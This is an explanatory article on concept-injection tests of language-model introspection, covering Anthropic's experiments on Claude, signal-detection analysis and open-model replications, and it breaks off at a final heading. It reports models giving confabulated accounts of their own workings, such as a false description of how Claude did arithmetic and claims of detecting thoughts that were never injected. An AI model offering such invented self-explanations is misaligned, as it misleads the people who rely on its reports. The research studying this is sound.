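# Perturbation tests of introspection in language models, and the explanations models make up

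## What a perturbation test of introspection measures

In a perturbation test of introspection, researchers change a language model's internal state in a known way, ask the model whether anything has changed, and compare its answer with what they did. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. These models readily describe their own workings, but the descriptions are often wrong. Introspection here means reporting one's own internal state in a way that depends on that state rather than on the input or one's earlier words. Confabulation, a term psychologists apply to people, means a report or reason that sounds sincere but has no basis in the state or cause it describes, and the term implies no intent to deceive.

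Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a well-documented confabulation by one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59 and found that it uses parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at about 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

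The school method seems to describe other models poorly too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, like turning the hand of a clock. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, found a related geometry in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, that model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February.

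Reconstructing a computation in this way is slow and only partly reliable. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the traced circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and their method captured only a fraction of the model's total computation. A perturbation test avoids the reconstruction because researchers create the fact that the model has to report, so they already know it.

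### Why asking is not enough

Language models train on text in which many people describe their own thoughts. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that this is enough for a model to act like an introspective agent, whether or not it is one. A model with no access to its own state could write the same paragraph about feeling uncertain as a model with excellent access. Asking further questions does not help much, because the model can answer them from the same learned patterns.

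Philosophers call this the gaming problem. *Missing the Subject*, a philosophical paper on introspection in language models, distinguishes shallow mimicry, in which the output merely resembles what a person would write, from deeper mimicry, in which the model simulates a typical person's internal states to produce that output. The usual worry about human self-reports is how reliable they are, but the paper argues that it is unclear whether a language model's reports are evidence of a mental life at all.

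There is also a dispute over what should count as introspection. On the "lightweight" account, a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states and can use that information to guide its behaviour. *Missing the Subject* rejects this account as too broad because it would include ordinary self-regulation in systems that plainly do not introspect. On this view, real introspection requires a subject that persists through the process and cannot be mistaken about whose state it is reporting. Without such a subject, even a perfectly reliable report would be only self-monitoring. Perturbation tests cannot settle this dispute, but they address the narrower, prior question of whether a model's report depends on the state it describes.

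### The internal state and how to change it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model that several of these experiments use, has 62 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Within the layers, attention heads carry information from one position to another, so a word early in a sentence can affect how the model processes a later one, while MLP blocks transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

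The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations, and they are what "internal state" means in most of these experiments. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. To find the direction for text in capital letters, researchers can record the activations while the model reads a prompt in capitals, record them again for a control prompt, and subtract the second set from the first. The difference is a steering vector. Adding it to the residual stream at some layer pushes the model towards the concept:

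h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation vector, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which steering of this kind made the model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge.

In concept injection, researchers use the same operation, adding the vector while they ask the model about its own state. In a typical trial they explain that someone may have injected a thought, then ask whether the model detects one and what it is about. On other trials they ask the same question without adding a vector. Because the wording is identical in both conditions, a systematic difference in how the answers begin must come from the change to the activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) dispute much of what others have concluded from such tests, but they grant that the design secures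 what they call privileged access, meaning that the input alone does not reveal the answer.

The same reasoning applies when the change doesn't represent a concept, such as when researchers add random noise to the activations or store the model's weights with fewer bits.

### Four conditions on a report

A model can describe its internal state correctly without introspecting, so Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four criteria that a description must meet to demonstrate what he calls introspective awareness.

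- Accuracy. The description must be true. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fails here, as does a model's claim to know something that it does not know.
- Grounding. The description must depend causally on the thing described, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it learned the phrase in training and would produce it without inspecting anything.
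- Internality. The causal route must run inside the model and not through the text it has already written. Golden Gate Claude seemed to register its obsession only after it had mentioned the bridge again and again. Anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.
- Metacognitive representation. The model must register the fact about its own state before or while it produces the report, and must not simply put the state into words. Suppose researchers stimulate the neurons that drive a model to write "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then complete the sentence with the word that the stimulation favours. The sentence is accurate, and it depends on the state by an internal route, yet nothing in the model need have recognised the state before the last word.

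Concept injection tests some of these criteria better than others. Researchers check accuracy by comparing the model's answer with their record of what they injected. They can establish grounding only by comparing the model's reports with and without the injection over many trials, because a single correct answer could be luck. To test internality, Lindsey counts a response only if the model reports the injection before writing the injected word.

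His evidence for metacognitive representation is indirect, as he acknowledges. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, not just what it is thinking about. An urge to write "bread" does not by itself make the model answer "yes", so he infers that the model must have registered something about the urge, perhaps only that it was out of place. Singh and colleagues reply that a fixed rule could produce the same result by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, without monitoring the state as such.

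### Four outcomes of a trial

Detection means reporting that something has changed, and identification means correctly reporting what changed. A model can do one without the other, so researchers need to distinguish the possible results.

| What the researchers did | What the model answered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Made a change | No change | Missed change |
| Made a change | A change, wrongly described | Detection with wrong content |
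| Made a change | A change, correctly described | Detection with right content |
| Made no change | A change | False positive |

A denial on a trial without a change is simply the correct answer.

A model can fail to detect an injected concept even when the concept affects its reply. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", one reply was, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector plainly affected the output, but the model's report of its own state was wrong. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently an apple. With "constellations" injected, Claude Opus 4.1 both reported an injected thought and named constellations. It added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly, a detail that nobody could check.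 Some of the "helpful-only" variants, versions of Claude that Anthropic trained to avoid refusing requests, claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected.

Some replies fall between the categories. In one, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" while describing its ordinary state, stopped, remarked that this was odd and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. By the end, the model had detected the injection and identified the concept correctly, but it could have inferred both from reading its own sentence. Under Lindsey's timing rule, the trial does not count as a success.

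In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) calculate three rates from the outcomes. The detection rate is the probability that the model reports an injection when there was one, and the false positive rate is the probability that it reports one when there was none. The introspection rate is the probability that the model both detects an injection and correctly identifies it on the same trial. They also measure forced identification, using a prefill, which is text that the experimenter places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. The prefill states that the model detects an injected thought, and the model then has to name the topic. This tests whether the model can name a concept separately from how readily it reports one.

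The researchers treat detecting an added vector as a more interesting ability than naming its concept. If they add a "bread" vector in a late layer, it is unsurprising that the model outputs "bread". To answer correctly whether a vector was added, the model must also compute whether its state fits the rest of the context.

### Hits, false positives and sensitivity

The detection rate, or hit rate, means little without the false positive rate, which is how often a model reports an injection when there was none. Macar and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It reported an injection on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at every strength except the highest. It also reported one on 42.3% of trials with no injection, so its answers didn't indicate whether an injection had taken place. Macar and colleagues therefore use the term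 "introspective awareness" only when the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate.

Claude Opus 4.1 did better with fewer hits. At the best layer and strength, Lindsey counted about 20% of injected trials as successes, and he saw no false positives in 100 trials without injection. Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics for judging how well an observer tells a faint signal from its absence, allows a comparison of the two models. Suppose that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence for a change, and that the observer answers yes when the evidence passes a threshold c. Without a change the evidence follows a bell curve centred on 0. With a change it follows a bell curve of the same width centred on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measured in standard deviations. If H is the hit rate, F the false positive rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

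F = 1 − Φ(c)

H = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

Writing z for the inverse of Φ and eliminating c gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart. The base Gemma model's d′ is within 0.1 of zero, although its hit rate is twice that of Opus 4.1.

For Opus 4.1 the formula at first breaks down, because z(0) is minus infinity and d′ would be infinite. But no false positives in 100 trials does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

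(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

A model that falsely reports an injection about 3 times in 100 could therefore have produced Lindsey's results. With fewer control trials, the upper bound on the false positive rate is higher. Lederman and Mahowald saw no false positives in 30 control trials with a Qwen model and none in 50 with a Llama model, and the same calculation gives upper bounds of about 9.5% and 5.8%.

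Putting the bound for Opus 4.1 into the formula gives

d′ = z(0.20) − z(0.0295) ≈ −0.84 + 1.89 = 1.05

So even with the false positive rate at its upper bound, the two bell curves are about one standard deviation apart. An observer with that sensitivity, shown one injected and one ordinary trial side by side, would pick out the injected one about 77% of the time. The hit rate is low because the threshold is strict, 1.89 standard deviations above the average evidence on ordinary trials. With the threshold halfway between the curves, the same observer would have about 70% hits and 30% false positives. If the true false positive rate were 1%, d′ would be about 1.5, and at 0.1% it would be about 2.2. A hundred control trials are too few to distinguish between these rates.

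The 20% is a rough figure. Lindsey chose the layer and strength that gave the best results, which tends to raise it. But he counted a success only if the model coherently named the concept and reported the injection before using the word, whereas any claim of an injected thought counted as a false positive when nothing had been injected. The rate of detection alone may therefore be higher than 20%, and the d′ for detection higher than 1.05.

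The formula also assumes that an injection adds evidence and leaves the threshold unchanged. An injected vector might instead lower the threshold, making the model more likely to answer yes to any question (yes-bias). Hits would then rise but false positives would not, because researchers count false positives on trials without an injection, and d′ would be just as high as if the injection had added evidence. To detect this, researchers have to inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

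## Injected-concept tests on Claude models

Claude Opus 4.1's 20% success rate comes from the experiment that introduced concept injection, which Anthropic published in October 2025. Lindsey tested nine production models (those released to customers), from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. He also tested helpful-only variants, which start from the same pretrained model but go through different post-training.

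### From a word to a vector

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Much of what a model computes at that point has nothing to do with bread. The activations also reflect the fact that a user has asked for something and that an answer is due. To remove this shared part, he recorded the activations for 100 other words, among them "honey", "jackets" and "justice", and subtracted their average:

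v = a(bread) − average a(baseline words)

He did the same for 50 randomly selected words. Most are concrete, such as "dust", "trumpets" and "volcanoes", but a few are abstract, such as "peace" and "secrecy". During the test, he scaled the vector v by α and added it to the residual stream h at the layer v came from, giving h′ = h + αv.

Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic, although real activation vectors are far longer. Suppose that the activations for "bread" are (5, 2, 7) and the baseline average is (5, 1, 3). The difference, v, is (0, 1, 4). If the residual stream during the test holds (2, 6, 1) and α is 2, then

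h′ = (2, 6, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 4) = (2, 8, 9)

The first number stays the same because "bread" did not differ from the other words there. If Lindsey left the vectors at their original length, as his description suggests, a strength of 1 adds the difference that asking about bread made, and a strength of 2 adds twice that.

The vector may contain more than the concept of bread. It comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about bread, so it could also include a readiness to do so. Lindsey accepts that his vectors may have meanings he did not intend. Anthropic answers in its summary of the research, *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), that the models correctly named many different concepts, so the vectors must at least roughly capture the intended meanings.

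### The question and the sweep

The test is a short conversation. A person who claims to study the internals of language models begins by telling the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind. They say they will do this on half of the trials and use the other half as controls. After a scripted "Ok." from the model, the person announces the first trial and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

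On injected trials, Lindsey adds the vector at every token from the blank line before "Trial 1" to the end of the model's answer. The model therefore processes the explanation of the experiment in its normal state, which in principle gives it ordinary activations to compare with the altered ones. Because the injection continues while the model answers, it also affects how much evidence of introspection a correctly named concept provides.

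Lindsey did not know which layer and strength would work best for an injection, so he tried layers spread roughly evenly through each model and strengths (α) of 1, 2, 4 and 8. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Responses were sampled with some randomness, so repeated trials could give different results.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers by the timing rule, which required the tested model to report an injection before naming the concept. The grading instructions were looser than the rule, because they listed "I find myself being drawn to the idea of", followed by the word, as an acceptable answer. That answer is closer to expressing an urge than to reporting that something is wrong, and it is unclear how many of the successes took this form.

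### How often the models succeeded

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and the other production models also had no false positives in 100 control trials. The prompt had told the models to expect an injection half the time, so a model with no information had no reason to favour "no". The lack of false positives despite this prompt fits the strict threshold that the signal-detection calculation gave for Opus 4.1.

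A 20% success rate in 50 trials is about 10 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. At this sample size, 10 successes and 5 successes are compatible with the same underlying rate, so small differences between models are weak evidence that their underlying rates differ.

In Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The other models also typically did best in the second half, though not always with such a clear peak. When Lindsey injected concepts into later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, or reported the injection only after mentioning the concept. One possible reason is that a vector added near the end can still change the next word but leaves the model few layers in which to detect anything unusual. The peak could also mark the layer where the model represents concepts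 most clearly, because each vector was injected into the layer it came from.

The kind of concept also mattered. At the best layer and a strength of 2, Lindsey tested 50 vectors each for famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success in every category and did best with abstract nouns such as "betrayal" and "tradition". Since the main list consists mostly of concrete things, the 20% figure depends partly on the choice of words.

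He also injected random vectors, which stand for no concept. Opus 4.1 never reported these until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials. Singh and colleagues had suggested that a fixed rule could print a report whenever the activations grew too large. Concept vectors produced reports at strength 2, where random vectors of the same length would have gone unreported, so a fixed rule that responds to size alone cannot explain the results, though one that responds to size in certain directions still could.

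### Differences between models

Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the experiment and also performed best, which Anthropic takes as a sign that introspection could become more reliable as models improve. The evidence for a trend is thin, because the two are successive versions of one model and Lindsey found no strong link between capability and success among the other models. The Claude models also differ in many ways besides capability, so he cannot say which difference explains the results.

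Post-training had a clearer effect. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only variants did better. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 correctly identified injected concepts significantly more often than they gave false positives. Other helpful-only models claimed to detect thoughts on many control trials. Each variant shares its pretrained network with the corresponding production model, so the difference must come from post-training, which seems to change how readily a model answers yes.

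Lindsey also tested some base models and concluded that post-training is key to bringing out strong introspective awareness. The base models often reported an injection when there was none, and none had a net score (the rate of correct identification minus the false positive rate) above zero. Suppose a base model reports a thought on 60% of injected trials and 40% of control trials, but names the right concept on only 10% of injected trials. Its net score is −30 percentage points, even though it can partly tell the two kinds of trial apart. So the base models failed at the combined task of detecting an injection and identifying the concept, but we can't tell from these scores whether they could detect an injection.

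### Too weak, too strong

Strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well for Opus 4.1, although the best strength varied with the concept. Anthropic describes this range as a "sweet spot". At lower strengths, the model usually said it detected nothing. This isn't necessarily a failure of introspection, since a small enough change might be impossible to notice. But the model also missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others, and Lindsey regards those misses as more genuine failures.

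At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the answer. With "dust" injected, the model wrote of a faint speck of dust, as if there were one in front of it. With "vegetables", it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", apparently no longer responding as an AI model. With "poetry", it described poetry as a living breath and never answered the question. Lindsey calls this state "brain damage". At still higher strengths, the output often became garbled.

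These failures show why a stronger injection doesn't always make the test easier. The vector the model has to report also disrupts the processing it needs to report it. A model might therefore fail to report a weak injection because there is too little to detect, and a strong one because it can no longer answer coherently.

### What the "all caps" reply establishes

The experiment's best-known example uses the vector for text in capital letters. Lindsey chose the prompts and injection strength for this and similar published examples, so they don't represent average performance. But he did not pick among several replies. The model always output the most probable token, so the same settings would produce the same reply each time.

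Without the injection, Opus 4.1 answered that it didn't detect any injected thought. With the injection, its answer contained several claims, some of which can be checked more fully than others.

| Part of the reply | Status |
|---|---|
| "I notice what appears to be an injected thought" | Verified: there was an injection, and without it the model denied one |
| The thought has to do with loudness or shouting | Verified: this fits a vector made from text in capitals |
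| The thought is "overly intense" | Not verified |
| It stands out "unnaturally" | Not verified |

The test verifies "I notice" only in the sense that the model's answer depended on the injection and described it correctly. It does not show that the model had an experience of noticing. The prompt supplied the term "injected thought", so the model did not have to find its own description of what had happened. Matching loudness to capital letters is reasonable because people use capitals to represent shouting, but the two concepts are not quite the same, and someone has to decide how close a description must be to count.

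The phrase "overly intense" could be an accurate description of the injection, since the researchers had added something that would not normally be there. It could equally describe shouting, which is intense by nature, or be the kind of thing people write about intrusive thoughts. A single reply cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could inject the same vector at several strengths and check whether the model uses such words more often as α rises. They could repeat this with quiet concepts to separate the intensity of the injection from the intensity of its subject.

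The experiment also doesn't show whether the injected concept stood out "unnaturally" to the model. A model might well use this phrase because it compared its state with the context, or because it had just read an explanation of artificial thoughts. Lindsey thinks both phrases are probably embellishments that the prompt encouraged.

Claims of emotion are even harder to check. When Lindsey injected vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", Opus 4.1 described emotional responses to the injections. He knew which concept he had added, but had no separate record of an emotional state to compare the claim with. A vector for "appreciation" could also make a model write appreciatively without any emotional response to the injection.

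Other replies mix in statements that are true but require no introspection. With "dust" injected, the model said that the concept did not quite match the conversation, but anyone who read the conversation could see that it had nothing to do with dust. With "secrecy", the model reported something like concealment and then wondered whether this was an injection or its own reflection on the task. To learn whether that doubt reflects self-observation, researchers would have to test whether the model expresses more doubt when the injection is weaker or absent.

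### Why the first words matter

Once the model has written "shouting", it can infer from the out-of-place word that something has changed. It has no such evidence when it begins its reply, so a difference between "I notice" and "I don't detect" has to come from the altered activations.

The concept's name is weaker evidence, because the injection is still pushing the model towards the concept when the model writes the name. A model that said "yes" by accident could therefore still name the right concept.

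Early detection might have another explanation: the vector could push the model towards talking about bread, which is easiest to do by answering "yes" to the standard question. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention bread either way, but it still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials. He also asked it unrelated questions and found that the vectors did not make it answer yes more often, though the open models in *Introspection or entropy?* did lean towards yes on such questions.

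The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a lot. When Lindsey removed it and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes on 20% of control trials and 42% of injected ones. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspective awareness of the concept. After an injection of "amphitheaters", one described grand concert halls and amphitheaters within the model's processing. The rise in yes answers could mean that the model often detected a change it couldn't name, or that the vectors made it more likely to say yes to a vague question.

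He also asked even more open-ended questions, such as what the model was thinking about or what was going on in its mind. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the other models. These answers are weaker evidence of introspection because a tendency to say the word is enough to produce them, as in the "love" example.

### Telling a thought from a text

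An injected concept might also make a model misread its input. Lindsey derived the vectors from the model's activations as it responded to text, so adding one could make the model respond as if the word "bread" were in its input. The model would then be reporting a hallucinated word rather than an internal state.

Lindsey tested whether the model could keep an injected concept apart from the text it was reading. He showed it a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly," and injected an unrelated concept only on that sentence's tokens. He then asked the model which word it thought about when it read the sentence. In a separate run with the same sentence and injection, he asked it to repeat the sentence. In both runs, he told it to answer immediately. A model that could keep the two apart should name the concept in the first run and copy the sentence without it in the second.

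Sonnet 4 again served as judge for the first question. It received the model's answer and ten words, including the injected concept, and chose the word most closely related to the answer, so chance performance was 10%. For the second question, the answer had to contain the exact sentence. Lindsey used 50 random sentence-concept pairs and counted those for which a model passed both parts. All the models he tested performed well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. He left out the helpful-only versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 because they did not answer in the required format.

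This test improves on the first in that the injection ends with the sentence, so it doesn't act directly on the tokens of the answer. To name the concept, the model has to retrieve it from earlier positions, which it can do through its attention heads. The result is also evidence against the simplest form of the misreading explanation, since the model can still tell what the page contains.

But this may have an ordinary explanation. A vector added two-thirds of the way through the model leaves the earlier layers at those positions unchanged, so the original words are still available there. Lindsey suggests that the model may use attention heads in early layers to repeat the line and heads in later layers to answer the question about its thoughts. He does not find the result particularly surprising, because earlier research had found abstract representations in the middle and late layers.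 He does find it notable that asking about the model's "thoughts" leads it to the right representations.

The test does not require detection, either, because the question assumes that the model is thinking of some word. The model never has to decide whether a thought is out of place. On the four criteria, the test offers evidence of accuracy and grounding but little about metacognitive representation. The results are also sensitive to the prompt's wording. The Opus models performed substantially worse when Lindsey removed the instruction to answer immediately. He therefore treats the result as proof that the ability exists and makes no claim about how general it is.

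For Opus 4.1, the best layer was the same as in the first test. This makes it less likely that the first test's peak was a chance result of searching many settings, and suggests that the two abilities share some mechanisms. In a separate experiment on words planted in the model's own reply, the best layer was only slightly past the halfway point, so Lindsey suspects that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than a single faculty of introspection.

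### An unusual situation for the model

Lindsey stresses that failure is the norm. At most layers and strengths other than the best he found, Opus 4.1 succeeds even less often. The successful transcripts are therefore not typical of the model's responses.

The setting is also unnatural, because models don't encounter concept injection in training or ordinary use. A model might do badly on the test because it hasn't learned to handle this kind of disturbance, yet still have some access to states that arise on their own. It might also do well because an artificial injection stands out more than a normal thought would. The experiment can show that some internal states affect a model's reports, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right when a user asks why it gave an answer.

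### Later Claude models

Lindsey finished his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the company has since released several more generations of Claude. No one appears to have published a repeat of his test, with hit and false positive rates, on a Claude model released in 2026. In the closest follow-up, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers told Claude that someone might have injected a thought, then injected "lightning" while the model was still reading the question. Claude reported that the thought was about lightning, and the researchers got the same result with many other concepts.

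They made their vectors in a different way from Lindsey. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the accompanying paper, explains the method, which it calls the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how a small change in each number of one vector would affect each number of another. The researchers computed it for changes to the residual stream at a given layer and their effects on the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to obtain a single table, J, for each layer. The direction for a word is then

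v(word) = u(word) × J

Here u(word) is the list of weights the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for that word. Adding v(word) raises the chance that the model will say the word now or later, on average across many contexts. The J-space is Anthropic's name for the states that the model can build from a few of these v(word) directions.

Lindsey recorded a vector while the model responded to a request about a word. The newer method looks for directions that make the model likely to say a word, so it is less surprising when Claude says it. The interesting questions are again whether the model reports an injection before naming the concept, and how often it reports one when there was none. In its summary of the test, Anthropic gives no success rate or false positive rate and doesn't specify which Claude model it used. The result extends the finding that Claude can name injected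 concepts, but doesn't show whether detection has become more reliable since Opus 4.1.

A related experiment gives clearer evidence of grounding. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby, so its report depended on the state they had changed. But Claude only had to produce the word that the state favoured. Like open questions about what a model is thinking, the experiment therefore does not test whether Claude recognised the state as its own.

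In the same research, Anthropic suppressed the J-space while asking Claude to describe what it was like to be itself. The answers stayed fluent but became flatter and more mechanical, as did Claude's descriptions of another person's experience in an imagined scene. This suggests that Claude uses the same machinery to write vivid descriptions of any character's inner life, including its own, so vivid detail in a self-report is not evidence that Claude is reporting its own state.

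Newer models' claims about their introspective abilities are separate from their test results. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic found Opus 5 called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time because of an inability to introspect. This caution may be warranted, given how often earlier models failed. But the answer is itself a self-report, and a model could learn to give it in training without examining anything.

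Outside researchers cannot easily settle the matter because they have no access to Claude's activations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* pointed out that only someone at Anthropic could run the decisive experiments on Claude. Others have turned to open models, including Lederman and Mahowald, who expanded the original list of 50 concepts to 821 for *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*.

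## Wrong guesses about what was injected

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both reported an injection and named the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored the two separately and recorded the models' wrong guesses. Most of these were the same few words, which Lederman and Mahowald take as a clue to how models detect an injection.

### More detection than identification

They tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using Lindsey's question and vectors made in much the same way as his. They added 771 common nouns, such as "airport", "grief" and "wizard", to his 50 words. They tried every concept at every combination of layer and strength, which gave 15 × 5 × 821 = 61,575 trials for Qwen and 8 × 4 × 821 = 26,272 for Llama. As in Lindsey's test, the injection continued while the model answered.

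Another model, Claude 3 Haiku, judged whether each answer was coherent, whether it claimed to detect a thought, and whether the concept it named was right, wrong or too vague to score. The rates below cover only coherent answers, because garbled text is no evidence for or against introspection. This makes the rates higher than they would be over all trials. If 60 of 100 answers are garbled and 20 of the other 40 report a thought, the detection rate is 50%, compared with 20% over all trials. For Llama, the researchers also left out injection strengths at which detection stayed below 25% at every layer.

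| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Detection at the worst layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Correct identification at the best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Correct identification at the worst layer | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Detection rates at the best layers are far above the upper bounds on the false positive rate (9.5% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama), but rates at the worst layers are below those bounds and may not reflect real detection. At many layers, a steered model was also about as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as to claim that it had received one itself, so Lederman and Mahowald trust the detection results only at layers where this happened less.

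Qwen detected injections best at layer 30 but named the injected concepts best at layer 70. If it detected an injection by recognising the concept, we would expect the two peaks to be close together. The gap hints that Qwen detects injections some other way, but the peaks coincide in Llama, so the evidence comes from only one model.

### Apples

Qwen reported a thought and named a specific wrong concept in 4,733 coherent answers. The concept was "apple" in 3,542 of them (74.8%), and "dog" came second with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3%, with "dog" third. "Apple" is not especially common in English, accounting for about 3 words in 100,000 in a large collection of film and television subtitles.

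Claude models have also wrongly named "apple". Lindsey found that when the helpful-only version of Opus 4 claimed to detect a thought on trials with no injection, it most often named "apple" or "elephant". When he injected a random vector or a concept vector with its sign reversed into Opus 4.1, the thoughts it reported included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". He saw no pattern in them and suspects that the model made them up.

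Part of Qwen's preference for the word "apple" is present without any injection. When Lederman and Mahowald asked the unsteered model to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. The probability was 35% for "Name a noun, any noun" and 2.4% for "Pick a random word". A model that has to supply a word, with no information about which one is right, may default to a word it already favours.

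That can't be the whole explanation, because "apple" is also Llama's most common guess after an injection. When Llama is simply asked to name a word, "apple" has a probability of only 0.01%, and the preferred answer is "cloud". Steering itself may make "apple" more likely. When the researchers injected ten concepts unrelated to food, such as "editor" and "situation", Qwen answered yes to "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" on 22.7% of trials. Without an injection, it answers no. The researchers don't settle on a cause.

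Apart from the apples, Qwen's wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, according to word ratings that psychologists have collected from large numbers of people. The guesses averaged 4.06 for concreteness on a five-point scale, compared with 3.70 for the injected concepts, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. They averaged 6.59 for pleasantness on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.79, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. Llama's wrong guesses were also more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, and they were more common words, though only 267 of them had usable ratings.

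### Default answers or blurred perception

Suppose someone glimpses a word on a card and has to say what it was. If the word was "bread", they might say "bred" or "cake", and we could learn something about the word from the mistake. Someone who only heard the card turn over would have to guess, and their guess would be the same whatever the word was.

Blurred perception and default answers differ in P(g | c), the probability of guess g when the concept is c. With blurred perception, P(g | c) is higher when g resembles c. With a default answer, P(g | c) = q(g) for every c, where q is a fixed list of the model's most common guesses and their probabilities, so the guess carries no information about the concept.

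Qwen's wrong guesses of "apple" look like default answers. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if a model has access to what was injected, its wrong guesses should be related to it, and they found no such relation.

However, their scoring weakens this argument. They told the grader to be very lenient and accept anything in the same area of meaning, such as "cold" for "snow" or "hamburger" for "food". Near misses therefore counted as correct, so the wrong guesses would have looked unrelated to the injected concepts even if the models had often come close.

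The number of correct answers is better evidence, because it already includes near misses. At layer 30, Qwen reported a thought in 53.9% of coherent answers. Correct identification never exceeded 13.9% at any layer, so at least 40 of those 53.9 points, about three quarters of the reports, were unrelated or vague. Blurred perception could explain this only if it were very blurred. The lenient rule probably also credited some default answers, since the concepts included "banana", "lemon" and "cherry", and "apple" would count as a near miss for all of them.

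### Showing the model the word

In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the scripted "Ok." in Lindsey's prompt with the name of the concept, so the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. They then injected "bread" and asked the usual question. If a model notices that something has happened and then looks for a likely concept, the stray word should help it name the concept more than it helps it notice the injection.

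The results fit this prediction. In Qwen, the largest gain in correct identification was 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35. The largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 points, from 22.7% to 34.1% at layer 75. So at least 6 of the 17.7 points must come from fewer wrong or vague answers rather than from new detections. In Llama, at layer 40, identification rose by 9.3 points and detection by 7.8. Identification gained more than detection at every layer in both models.

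Neither model ever reported an injection in response to the stray word alone. The models therefore probably don't detect injections from oddities in their own text, at least when the oddity is this small.

The unprimed rates in this experiment don't match those in the first. Qwen's detection rate without the stray word peaked at 36.6% here, far below the 53.9% in the first experiment, so rates with and without the word can be safely compared only within this experiment. The result could also mean that Qwen had a faint sense of the injected concept and the stray word made it clearer, just as a person may hear a mumbled word clearly after seeing it written down. This would also improve identification more than detection.

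### Stopping the injection before the answer

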